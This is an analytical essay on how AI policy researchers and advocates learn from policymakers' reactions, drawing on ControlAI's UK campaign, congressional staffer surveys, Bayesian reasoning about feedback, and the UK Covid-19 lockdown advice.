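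Companies can also move quickly. On 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on AI, OpenAI published a complete framework for federal AI law. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). In September, the company contacted several congressional offices to press for action, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

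It is hard to tell from meeting records whether donating helps people get meetings with politicians, because donors and the politicians who meet them may simply agree with each other. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All these members had donated to political campaigns. The group's emails called them "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and "local constituents" to the rest, but were otherwise the same.

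| Most senior person offered | Offices told "donors" | Offices told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior staffer or the member | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The word "donors" did not clearly affect whether a group got a meeting, but it greatly affected whom the group met. The differences in the first two rows are unlikely to be due to chance, although they rest on few offices, since 12.5 per cent of the donor group is only eight. Kalla and Broockman caution that the reason for the result is unclear. Offices might have wanted money, or might have assumed that donors knew more or cared more. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about influence, because only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups.

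The bottom row is fairly encouraging for a feedback loop, since about half the offices gave a meeting to a group that had sent no more than two emails. A researcher who wants to know how a licensing bill would be received can probably reach somebody in Congress, especially with a local constituent along. Reaching somebody who can say what the senator would trade for it is much harder, and a researcher without donors or a local connection is at a disadvantage compared with either group in the experiment.

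### How many people do the asking

Few people in AI governance meet with policymakers as a main part of their job. In 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people by job title, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and split the time of managers and support staff between the two groups.

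Green-Lowe was trying to save an advocacy organisation at the time and was arguing that funders should move money from research to advocacy. He kept the list of names private, so others can't check how he classified them without asking. He left out the Center's own ten staff, whom he expected to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. Some researchers also do a little advocacy. If each spent a tenth of the working week on it, at half the effectiveness of a professional, Green-Lowe reckons the ratio would be about 180 to 65, or 2.8. Neither adjustment puts advocates in the majority, though classifying job titles differently might change the ratio more than either does.

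For comparison, García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe's count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because most of these lobbyists presumably spent much of their time on tax, antitrust and other non-AI matters. The companies' lobbyists do have the clear advantage of working for the same employer as the people whose plans they are defending.

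The Center never had more than ten full-time employees, yet by May 2025 it had held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years. It aimed to meet most of the staffers responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including edits to protect the financial independence of safety officials. None of those bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. That explanation is plausible, but it also spares the Center blame. He didn't name the offices, so outsiders can't confirm the edits.

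### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The best documented effort to raise AI risk with policymakers is ControlAI's in the UK. García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and 126 of those were with parliamentarians in person, not just their staff. About 42 per cent were with MPs, 35 per cent with members of the Lords and 22 per cent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and relied on cold emails and persistent follow-up.

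At the end of a briefing, the team asked the parliamentarian to sign a short statement. It cites experts' warnings that AI could cause human extinction, says that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three of ControlAI's nine to 15 staff worked on this. Perhaps five to ten of the signatures came from a separate campaign that got members of the public to email their representatives.

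About one in three of the lawmakers the team had met by May 2025 signed. By May 2026 the rate was about 48.5 per cent, counting only people who didn't support the campaign before their meeting. The pitch may have improved. García Martínez also says that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Later signatories could also take comfort from seeing colleagues they trusted on the list. Both rates leave out everyone who ignored the emails, so they don't describe Parliament as a whole. The 125 signatories are about 9 per cent of all British parliamentarians, including the devolved ones.

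The evaluation by lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and placed it among the fastest and most efficient. Two of the eight are poor comparisons because they recruited local councillors or ordinary voters. The other six are listed below.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months |
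| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion on climate | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 | 3 years |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
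| Results UK | Joined all-party groups | Over 375 | 40 years |

ControlAI recruited faster than Zero Hour, the campaign most like it, but won over roughly three MPs a month compared with seven for the People's Pledge. However, most of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days, whereas hardly anyone in Parliament had heard of superintelligence in 2024. ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date. The evaluation counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make the period about 20 months and lower the overall rate by a fifth. The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act, while ControlAI's campaign has not yet produced a law.

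The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They took much of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and recommended that donors give it more money. They disclose the connection and ask for criticism. The number of signatures is easy to check because signing is public. A friendly evaluator could most easily favor ControlAI when choosing which campaigns to compare it with, and an outsider might have included some recent failures.

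The campaign has also started in other countries. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and met more than 90 congressional offices in Washington, according to Andrea (2026), who works there. So a few people can reach many policymakers within two years, even without insiders or much money.

Those policymakers' answers are less useful to someone designing a law. A signature shows that an MP will publicly support binding regulation, which is worth knowing, especially since staffers and MPs had warned at the outset that nobody would sign. It doesn't show whether the MP would vote for a licensing requirement, and the statement doesn't specify a regulator, threshold or penalty that an MP could object to. ControlAI has since contributed to a more specific proposal, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres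 or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel MP, a ControlAI supporter, tabled it in March 2026. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, and the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Objections from MPs and officials to its wording would help anyone drafting a similar power, but the evaluation doesn't report any.

### What happens to the answers

Part of the reason is that policymakers speak in confidence. Green-Lowe says that naming the three offices that took the Center for AI Policy's edits would have been "a serious breach of DC norms". On its *Bill Endorsements* page, the Center offered to review any office's draft legislation and comment discreetly. In Britain, ministers publish their meetings, but MPs don't have to. The evidence that confidentiality restricts what advocates publish is fairly direct, but it comes from only a few people.

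However, confidentiality applies much more to who said something than to what they said. Green-Lowe describes all three sets of edits without naming anyone, and a researcher needs only the description. An advocate could similarly report that four offices in one party thought a licence would take too long to issue. But in a small committee where only one or two members are interested in AI, even an anonymous objection could identify the person who made it.

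Judging by what is public, few advocates write such things down for others. García Martínez has written more than most, and her two accounts are good on how lawmakers respond to the subject. One lawmaker, for example, assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, and another interrupted to ask what a single parliamentarian was supposed to do about it. She says hard policy questions came up repeatedly in the briefings and took the team months to think through, but because she was writing to help other advocates, she mostly doesn't say what the questions were. A researcher would probably learn more from a list of those questions than from the rest of what she wrote.

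The Center's 406 meetings left behind even less. Green-Lowe has written publicly that offices asked where a new agency would sit and constantly wanted to know what other interest groups thought of the bill. He also reports that staffers stared blankly at any talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research and soon ended the meeting, while talk of mandatory audits got the Center invited back. These findings are useful, if somewhat dated, but there are only a handful, and he published them largely because he needed to raise money. When the Center closed, a former employee gathered its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. Anything else the staffers said is in those documents or in people's memories.

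Advocates may tell researchers far more in private, since Washington's AI policy circle is small and people in it talk to each other. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so the claim that researchers don't hear policymakers' answers is based on a thin public record and advocates' complaints.

Green-Lowe's case for advocacy omits the feedback that advocates could give researchers. He treats the value of AI governance work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. Researchers raise Q, advocates raise P, and information flows from researchers to advocates. On that view, hiring more advocates helps only by getting ideas a better hearing. But in his story about NIST, talking to officials improved the idea. If advocates regularly reported what they heard, they would raise Q as well, and the case for hiring them would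 be stronger than the one he makes. If nobody asked for their notes, hiring more of them would produce more reactions that researchers never see.

Researchers may not be asking because their careers give them little reason to. Advocates who make this argument usually say that research rewards novelty, and that changing which department issues a licence is not a novel finding, however much it might help a bill. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence about hiring or promotion in AI governance, only figures on funding and training. A former Center employee, who wants advocacy to get a larger share of AI safety funding, estimated that it gets less than 3 per cent, and counted more than ten fellowships that train people for AI safety research and none that leads directly into advocacy. Those figures would explain a shortage of advocates, but not why a researcher who knows an advocate wouldn't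 call and ask. Another possible reason is that researchers believe advocates only use existing knowledge and don't produce any, though this is just an impression García Martínez has sometimes had.

There is even less evidence on turnover. If the staffer who explained an objection leaves, researchers returning with a revised draft have to start again with someone new. That must happen sometimes, but none of these accounts includes a figure for how often staffers who handle AI change jobs. Elections are a clearer cause of turnover. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 general election, because its members all belonged to the party that lost. Advocates leave as well. Most of the volunteers who founded the Center quit soon after it made its first professional hires, and less than two years later the organisation no longer existed.

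By contrast, the limits on lobbying by American charities are set by law. Most AI governance research gets its money from gifts to 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct these gifts, but the charities may do only a small amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as the Center, can lobby much more freely, but donors can't deduct their gifts, and many foundations can't give to it at all. Green-Lowe estimated that a charity would have been allowed to do about 40 per cent of the Center's work. The law pushes research and advocacy into separate organisations with separate donors, which is a good reason to expect policymakers' reactions to get lost between them.

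But the limits are narrower than cautious researchers may assume. A charity's nonpartisan research can take a position on a policy, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. Asking a staffer why a published idea would fail is also quite different from urging a vote for it, though a charity would be wise to check with a lawyer before asking such questions regularly. A charity that avoids lobbying altogether can still ask advocates how their meetings with policymakers went.

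## How far a policymaker's reaction can be trusted

Early in its British campaign, ControlAI showed its statement to some staffers and MPs, who all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes that at times she believed them. ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

The advisers were clearly wrong to say "nobody", because some lawmakers signed. If they meant that most of their colleagues would refuse, they were closer to the truth, because more than half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed did not sign. The advisers may have judged the typical parliamentarian fairly well, but ControlAI needed only a willing minority. A researcher who hears that nobody would support a proposal should therefore work out how many supporters it needs. An open letter can do well with 50 MPs, but a contested law needs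 a majority.

The wording also made signing safer than the word "extinction" suggests. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for reducing the risk of extinction, so a signatory who faces a hostile question can point to them. García Martínez introduces the risk the same way at briefings because she thinks she lacks the authority to make the claim convincingly herself. Some signatories might have refused to sign a sentence that made the claim in their own name.

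Signing a statement also commits a policymaker to much less than voting for a law. The signatures are public, but the account of the advice comes only from ControlAI, and García Martínez doesn't say how many people gave it. Advocates have more reason to write about advice they ignored successfully than about advice they should have taken. Other campaigns may have kept a frightening word and failed, and nobody published an account.

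Some outside evidence suggests that the word "extinction" didn't deter every policymaker. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the extinction warning in a House of Lords debate, said that reducing the risk should be "the global priority", and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). By July, Fortune (2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the campaign. Both peers were willing to take a public position, but Lord Fairfax's speech is not an independent assessment of the risk because ControlAI helped prepare it.

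García Martínez concludes that advocates should ask how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and should want much more evidence before changing a core message than a peripheral one. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to do, because giving up the core of a proposal is a bigger loss, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what to believe. How much a team cares about licensing doesn't affect whether the Senate would pass it, and a team that demands more evidence whenever it dislikes the answer could dismiss any objection.

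### What the reaction costs

A favourable reaction is better evidence when it costs the policymaker more. The usual order, from cheapest to most expensive, is roughly this:

| Reaction | Cost to the policymaker | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Polite meeting | Less than an hour, often a staffer's | Willingness to listen |
| Private advice | Some thought | What they believe, or want the visitor to believe |
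| Public statement | Some risk to their reputation | Support for a general aim |
| Sponsored amendment | Staff time, favours from colleagues, and a text that opponents can attack | Support for a specific rule |
| Vote | Possible conflict with their party, donors or voters | Support when the outcome depends on it |
| Money for enforcement | Less money for something else | Willingness to have the rule carried out |

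The order has exceptions. A policymaker risks little by voting for a bill that is certain to fail or by voting the same way as the whole party, and some sponsors expect to withdraw their amendments. But support still tends to shrink as it requires more of policymakers. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, while eleven had co-sponsored the amendment on emergency shutdowns, although ControlAI may not have asked all the signatories to co-sponsor it.

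Courtesy is the main reason to discount reactions that take a policymaker little effort. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff are usually polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. She pays more attention to what they do afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament. An introduction is a useful sign because the policymaker is risking a little of their own standing with the colleague.

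Policymakers usually risk nothing by rejecting a proposal. An adviser who calls it hopeless loses nothing if the advocate gives up, and can't be blamed if the advocate goes ahead and fails. Some refusals are also bargaining positions. A senator who would accept a licence for the largest training runs may still insist that the bill is dead unless the threshold goes up, because admitting they would accept less would weaken their bargaining position. A researcher who takes this at face value concedes the higher threshold and gets nothing in return. It helps to ask what the senator would do in exchange for the change, and to look for a specific offer such as co-sponsoring the bill, because a reply like "that would help" doesn't commit the senator to anything.

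### What officials get wrong about voters

Policymakers often justify a refusal by saying that voters would never accept the proposal. Researchers can check such claims against voter surveys, and when they do, they tend to find that policymakers have misjudged public opinion.

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of the top policy staff of members of Congress, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. The researchers asked each staffer what percentage of people in the member's district or state would agree with each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates of local opinion, mostly from a national survey of about 50,000 people. Replies came from 101 staffers in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. Congress had recently considered all five issues, so these staffers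 had good reason to know what the members' constituents thought.

Most of the congressional staffers surveyed misjudged opinion in their districts. Ninety-one per cent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, which was at least 73 per cent in every district, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing Barack Obama's health care law, while nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it.

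Staffers' own opinions were one of the best predictors of their errors. On every issue, staffers who supported the policy gave higher estimates of its popularity than those who opposed it. The gap ranged from 17 percentage points, on infrastructure spending, to 36. Psychologists call this egocentric bias. The staffers had worked in Congress for nine years on average, but experience didn't make their estimates more accurate, and a close election ahead made little difference.

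The other strong predictor of larger errors was whether staffers relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups. This is a correlation, but an experiment in the same survey also suggests that the source matters. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked staffers to imagine receiving letters about a bill and randomly varied who had sent them. Staffers were more likely to see the letters as representative of their constituents if they came from businesses than if they came from ordinary constituents.

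A second experiment suggests that about 45 per cent of staffers had changed their view of a policy after talking to a donor, but the estimate is very imprecise. To avoid asking staffers to admit this directly, the researchers showed half of them a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and asked how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their boss. The average count was 2.84 with the short list and 3.30 with the long one, and the estimate comes from the difference. Because there were so few respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 100 per cent.

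Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, found similar errors among politicians themselves. In October 2014 they surveyed candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, and got 1,803 responses, a rate of 20.8 per cent. They compared the candidates' estimates of opinion in their districts with a survey of 56,200 Americans.

| Policy | Average support in the district | Politicians' average estimate |
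|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police questioning of anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, and Republicans made the larger errors. Broockman and Skovron suspect this was partly because of who contacted the politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House representative's office.

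When the same kinds of people contact every office, the offices make the same mistake, and asking more of them won't correct it. An older argument in political science held that such errors don't matter much because some politicians will guess too high and others too low, but this works only if the errors are independent. The conservative lean may not be permanent. Broockman and Skovron expected that protests against Donald Trump could shrink or reverse it. A later study of unelected elites, discussed in an interview for the Niskanen Center, found less support for a general conservative bias, but it did find that elites strongly tend to think the public agrees with them.

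None of these studies is about AI, but companies have most of the AI meetings with ministers and senior officials, so policymakers may well share the error of overestimating how many voters agree with the companies' objections. García Martínez brings a poll to her briefings in which 87 per cent of the British public said that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI commissioned the poll, so an independent one would be more persuasive. Still, Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll, or a few dozen phone calls, changed how legislators voted. An objection about voters is among the easier ones to answer, provided the adviser believes it and isn't using it to end the conversation.

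Politicians judged relative support better than absolute support. In the 2014 survey, those whose districts were more liberal on an issue generally knew it, even though their estimates were too low. The congressional staffers did worse, and within each party their guesses were mostly unrelated to local opinion. Asking a policymaker which of two licensing drafts would face less opposition may therefore be more useful than asking whether either could pass. But the evidence is mixed, and it comes from questions about voters, whom policymakers may know less well than they know their colleagues.

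### What legislators say about AI

Most legislators started thinking about advanced AI recently, if at all, so their first reaction to a proposal may not last. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported a YouGov survey in which only 23 per cent of British MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. About 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Someone who believes that will naturally find it absurd to require a licence for training AI. Their rejection mostly reflects what they knew at the time, and a briefing might change it.

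More recent surveys of legislators are small. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered in March 2026. Thirty-eight per cent were undecided about whether the government should use AI more. Among Democrats, 73 per cent wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7 per cent wanted the states to. Among Republicans, 28 per cent preferred federal regulation and 40 per cent preferred state regulation. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 7 per cent one person. The party gap on federal regulation is probably real, but the smaller differences are too unreliable for an advocate to base a strategy on.

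A CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides, published in February 2026, found that 57 per cent wanted a combination of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Only 37 per cent backed purely federal regulation, the approach that HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* attributes to Trump. These figures show what aides would like rather than what they think Congress will do.

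The best source for this is a survey of 85 senior staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025). Twenty-five per cent thought Congress was likely to pass a law overriding state AI rules in 2026, and 70 per cent thought it unlikely. For limits on semiconductor exports, the figures were 23 and 58 per cent, and almost a fifth said they didn't know. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June Congress had stalled on federal AI regulation while the states went ahead, so the majority's forecast about state rules had held up so far.

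Party loyalty seems to affect these forecasts. The law on state rules was expected by 38 per cent of Republicans and 11 per cent of Democrats. In February 2025, 76 per cent of Democratic staffers surveyed thought a government shutdown was likely that year, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans. By September, shortly before the shutdown began, the figures were 85 and 74 per cent. Staffers from the two parties may come to agree as an event gets closer and the facts become harder to dispute. For a proposal that is a year or more from a vote, a researcher should ask people in both parties and expect them to disagree.

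Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) marks the shutdown forecast as correct, along with two forecasts about elections for governor. It doesn't mark any forecasts as wrong, and two of the three were nearly unanimous predictions made weeks before the vote, so this is weak evidence of skill. Still, the results suggest that staffers can be reasonable judges of events they watch every day, even if they misjudge their constituents.

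The most detailed survey of legislators on AI predates ChatGPT. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 American state legislators to take part between December 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 offices responded, or about 2 per cent. They were broadly similar to legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and experience, though more Republican. They may still have been unusually interested in AI, since they chose to answer a survey about it.

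In the survey, 96 per cent of respondents supported the careful management of AI. About two-thirds thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to manage it. Among Democrats, 67 per cent preferred formal government regulation, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans. Support for giving government more AI expertise and capacity was 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

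Jacobson and colleagues followed the same change through the Illinois legislature. In 2019, a bill passed with support from both parties that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against an amendment requiring some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, even though it had no enforcement provisions. They suggest that the early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw the bill as a first step and Republicans saw it as a way to head off stronger rules.

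ControlAI's signatories may disagree in a similar way about what they support, because "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" is about as general as a call for careful management. An advocate could check by showing them a licensing clause and counting how many still agree.

### Agreeing and then doing nothing

A sincere, well-informed policymaker can also favour a proposal and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) measured how often this happens in American cities. Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services, ran 73 trials with 67 departments in 30 cities. Most tested a letter or email asking people to do something, such as pay a traffic fine. In 21 of the trials the city already sent a similar message, and in the other 52 the message was new.

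These proposals should have been very easy to adopt. They were cheap, city staff had helped design them, lawyers had cleared them, and the team had tried to test only changes that the city could plausibly keep. DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department, starting in March 2021, and found that cities had adopted the tested change in only 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 per cent.

They also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results. A policy brief on the study by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compares the average forecasts of 118 people with what the cities did.

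| Type of trial | Forecast adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a message the city already sent | 41% | 67% |
| Introduced a new message | 30% | 12% |
| Had a statistically significant positive effect | 47% | 30% |
| Had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% |

The forecasters were close on the overall rate, predicting 32 per cent, but they were wrong about the reasons. Cities mostly kept what fitted into something they were already doing, whereas the forecasters had expected them to mostly keep what worked. When a trial had needed a new message, cities usually stopped sending any message at all. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. The pattern held for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and among trials within the same city, though the researchers can't completely rule out some hidden difference between the departments.

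This matters for a feedback loop because researchers revise a proposal according to the reasons they hear. An adviser could be right that a bill will probably fail but give the wrong reason, leading its designers to fix the wrong thing. The officials in this study did give a sensible explanation when asked directly. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees from 25 trials that had worked but led to no change, and 45 other city policymakers, which of seven things would most help them adopt a successful message. Both groups put a high value on getting leaders to make adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful.

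AI legislation costs much more than letters about traffic fines and faces much more opposition, which if anything makes the low adoption rate more worrying. A rule that adds a question to a form companies already file is more likely to survive in practice than one that needs a new office, even if legislators like both equally. The study also has rare data on staff turnover. Cities adopted 33 per cent of the changes when the official who had worked on the trial was still there and 19 per cent when that person had left, although the difference could be due to chance.

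### How far one "no" should move an estimate

Researchers can use probability to work out how much weight a reaction deserves. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a serious attempt to pass a licensing bill would succeed. They ask an adviser who is cautious about anything new. If the attempt would fail, the adviser says "no" 95 per cent of the time. If it would succeed, the adviser still says "no" 70 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after hearing one "no" is:

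(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24

A "no" lowers the estimate only from 30 to 24 per cent, because this adviser would probably have said "no" whether or not the attempt would succeed. A "yes" would raise it to 72 per cent, because the adviser says "yes" 30 per cent of the time when the attempt would succeed and 5 per cent of the time when it would fail. If politeness led the adviser to say "yes" to a quarter of the proposals that would fail, a "yes" would raise the estimate only to 34 per cent.

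The adviser's own opinion also matters, since staffers' opinions strongly influenced their guesses about voters. An adviser who dislikes licensing might say "no" 95 per cent of the time when the attempt would fail and 90 per cent of the time when it would succeed. That "no" would lower the estimated chance of success by about one percentage point. A "no" from an adviser who wants the bill to pass deserves much more weight.

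Now suppose that five of the original cautious advisers all say "no". If they reached their views independently, the chance of success falls to about 9 per cent:

(0.30 × 0.70⁵) / (0.30 × 0.70⁵ + 0.70 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.09

If all five are repeating one opinion circulating in their building, the researchers have in effect heard it once, and their estimate should stay near 24 per cent. If the researchers can't tell, their estimate should be somewhere in between, at about 18 per cent if they think the two explanations are equally likely.

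The percentages for how often an adviser says "no" are invented, and nobody has the records needed to measure them for AI policy. But the difference between 9 and 24 per cent could easily decide whether a team keeps working on a bill, so it is worth finding out where each opinion came from. An adviser who says "everyone knows that won't pass" is probably repeating someone else's opinion, but a researcher can check a claim like "the chair refused to schedule a similar bill last spring." If three advisers mention the same chair, their opinions count as one piece of evidence.

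The advice about "extinction" may have been a shared opinion of this kind. An MP who expects every colleague to refuse has a good reason to refuse too, so the belief could have been self-fulfilling until a few people signed. The signatures aren't independent, because later signatories could see their colleagues' names on the list, so the first ten names are better evidence of what an MP will risk than the last ten.

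## What happens when experts guess what is politically possible

ControlAI asked people in Parliament whether anyone would sign its statement, and then tested their answer. Experts often skip both steps. They guess which proposals politicians would reject and leave those out of their advice, so politicians never get the chance to prove the guess wrong. Some of Britain's scientific advisers did this early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a public inquiry has since asked them why.

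### Lockdown in Britain, January to March 2020

In a crisis, the British government takes scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which doesn't make policy. SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it, with England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, as co-chair. The specialist groups that reported to it included SPI-M-O, which modelled how the virus might spread and what various measures would do, and SPI-B, which advised on how people would behave. SAGE's conclusions reached ministers largely through Vallance and Whitty. Neil Ferguson was a prominent modeller who sat on both SAGE and SPI-M-O, but he says in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that he had no discussions with ministers at any point in the pandemic.

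The day after SAGE's first meeting, Wuhan locked down. Nobody knew whether that would work. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), Steven Riley, another modeller on SPI-M-O, argues that Britain should have actively considered a lockdown from that day, because the people with the most experience of the virus had decided to try one. Instead, officials spent February asking the modellers narrower questions, such as what closing schools would do and how far other measures could delay the peak, but not whether any measures could keep the virus contained. These questions frustrated Riley, but it was the end of February before he started to worry that nobody was considering anything harsher.

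The modellers could have studied a lockdown without being asked, since they often brought their own analyses to SPI-M-O. John Edmunds, a member of the group, told the inquiry that they didn't do more because it wasn't clear "such radical measures were politically acceptable" (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's main report on government decisions). He thinks the group should have spent more time on these measures in early March.

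Ferguson gave The Times a similar account in December 2020. The advisers had watched China and thought that a one-party state could lock people down but a European government couldn't get away with it. Then, on 9 March 2020, Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country. The advisers learned from that decision that a European democracy could impose a national lockdown, though they learned little about the virus from it.

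Britain introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, modelling indicates that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Critics of lockdowns reject this, and one writing for UnHerd (2025) accused the inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected deaths.

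The guess about politics was only one cause of the delay. The BBC's Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the inquiry also found that containment had failed by 12 March, and that the experts didn't advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty also didn't want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment, which sounds like a diplomatic consideration as much as a medical one.

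Even someone who thinks lockdowns were a mistake should want ministers to have had a proper estimate of a lockdown's effects. Without that estimate, ministers couldn't have good reasons for rejecting a lockdown or for imposing one.

### What ministers had not said

The advisers were guessing partly because ministers hadn't told them what the government wanted. Hallett found that the advisory groups lacked clear policy objectives and "red lines" (limits on what the government would consider), which made the modellers conservative about which measures to study. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that scientists could give more informative advice if they knew more about the objectives and constraints behind a policy. He said the government had asked SAGE to set out policy options in earlier emergencies. This time nobody asked for strategic options before April 2020, when the country was already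 in lockdown.

Advisers can't easily fill this gap themselves, because the best option depends on the government's goal. A government that wants to keep schools open needs different advice than one that wants the fewest possible infections, even if advisers use the same model for both.

Ministers have a political reason to keep quiet about their objectives. At the hearing, the inquiry's chair suggested to Riley that any list of objectives will offend someone, because a minister who leaves out education will be accused of ignoring children, and one who leaves out infections will seem to have forgotten people with long Covid. Riley agreed that the choice was very hard, but said that if ministers don't choose a framework, everyone else makes up their own. He wanted governments to work through their objectives in advance for the emergencies they can reasonably foresee. Ministers have similar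 reasons not to say in public which AI laws are out of the question, so researchers may have to ask them in private.

When advice passes through several layers, each layer can make its own guess. Suppose that modellers, an expert committee and senior officials each pass on a radical option 70 per cent of the time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that the option reaches a minister is:

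0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

The minister hears about the option only about one time in three, even though each person in the chain is more likely to pass it on than drop it. These numbers are invented, and people who work together will tend to drop the same options, which would raise the chance that the option reaches the minister. When it doesn't, the minister can't correct a wrong guess about its political feasibility.

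Closer contact helped in Britain. From December 2020, the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the scientists what a source quoted by Hallett calls a "better understanding of what could be conceivable policy". Contact also has drawbacks. Vallance said the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and SPI-M-O became overwhelmed with requests to model very specific policies. Whitty thought it would have helped to have a central clearing house where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests.

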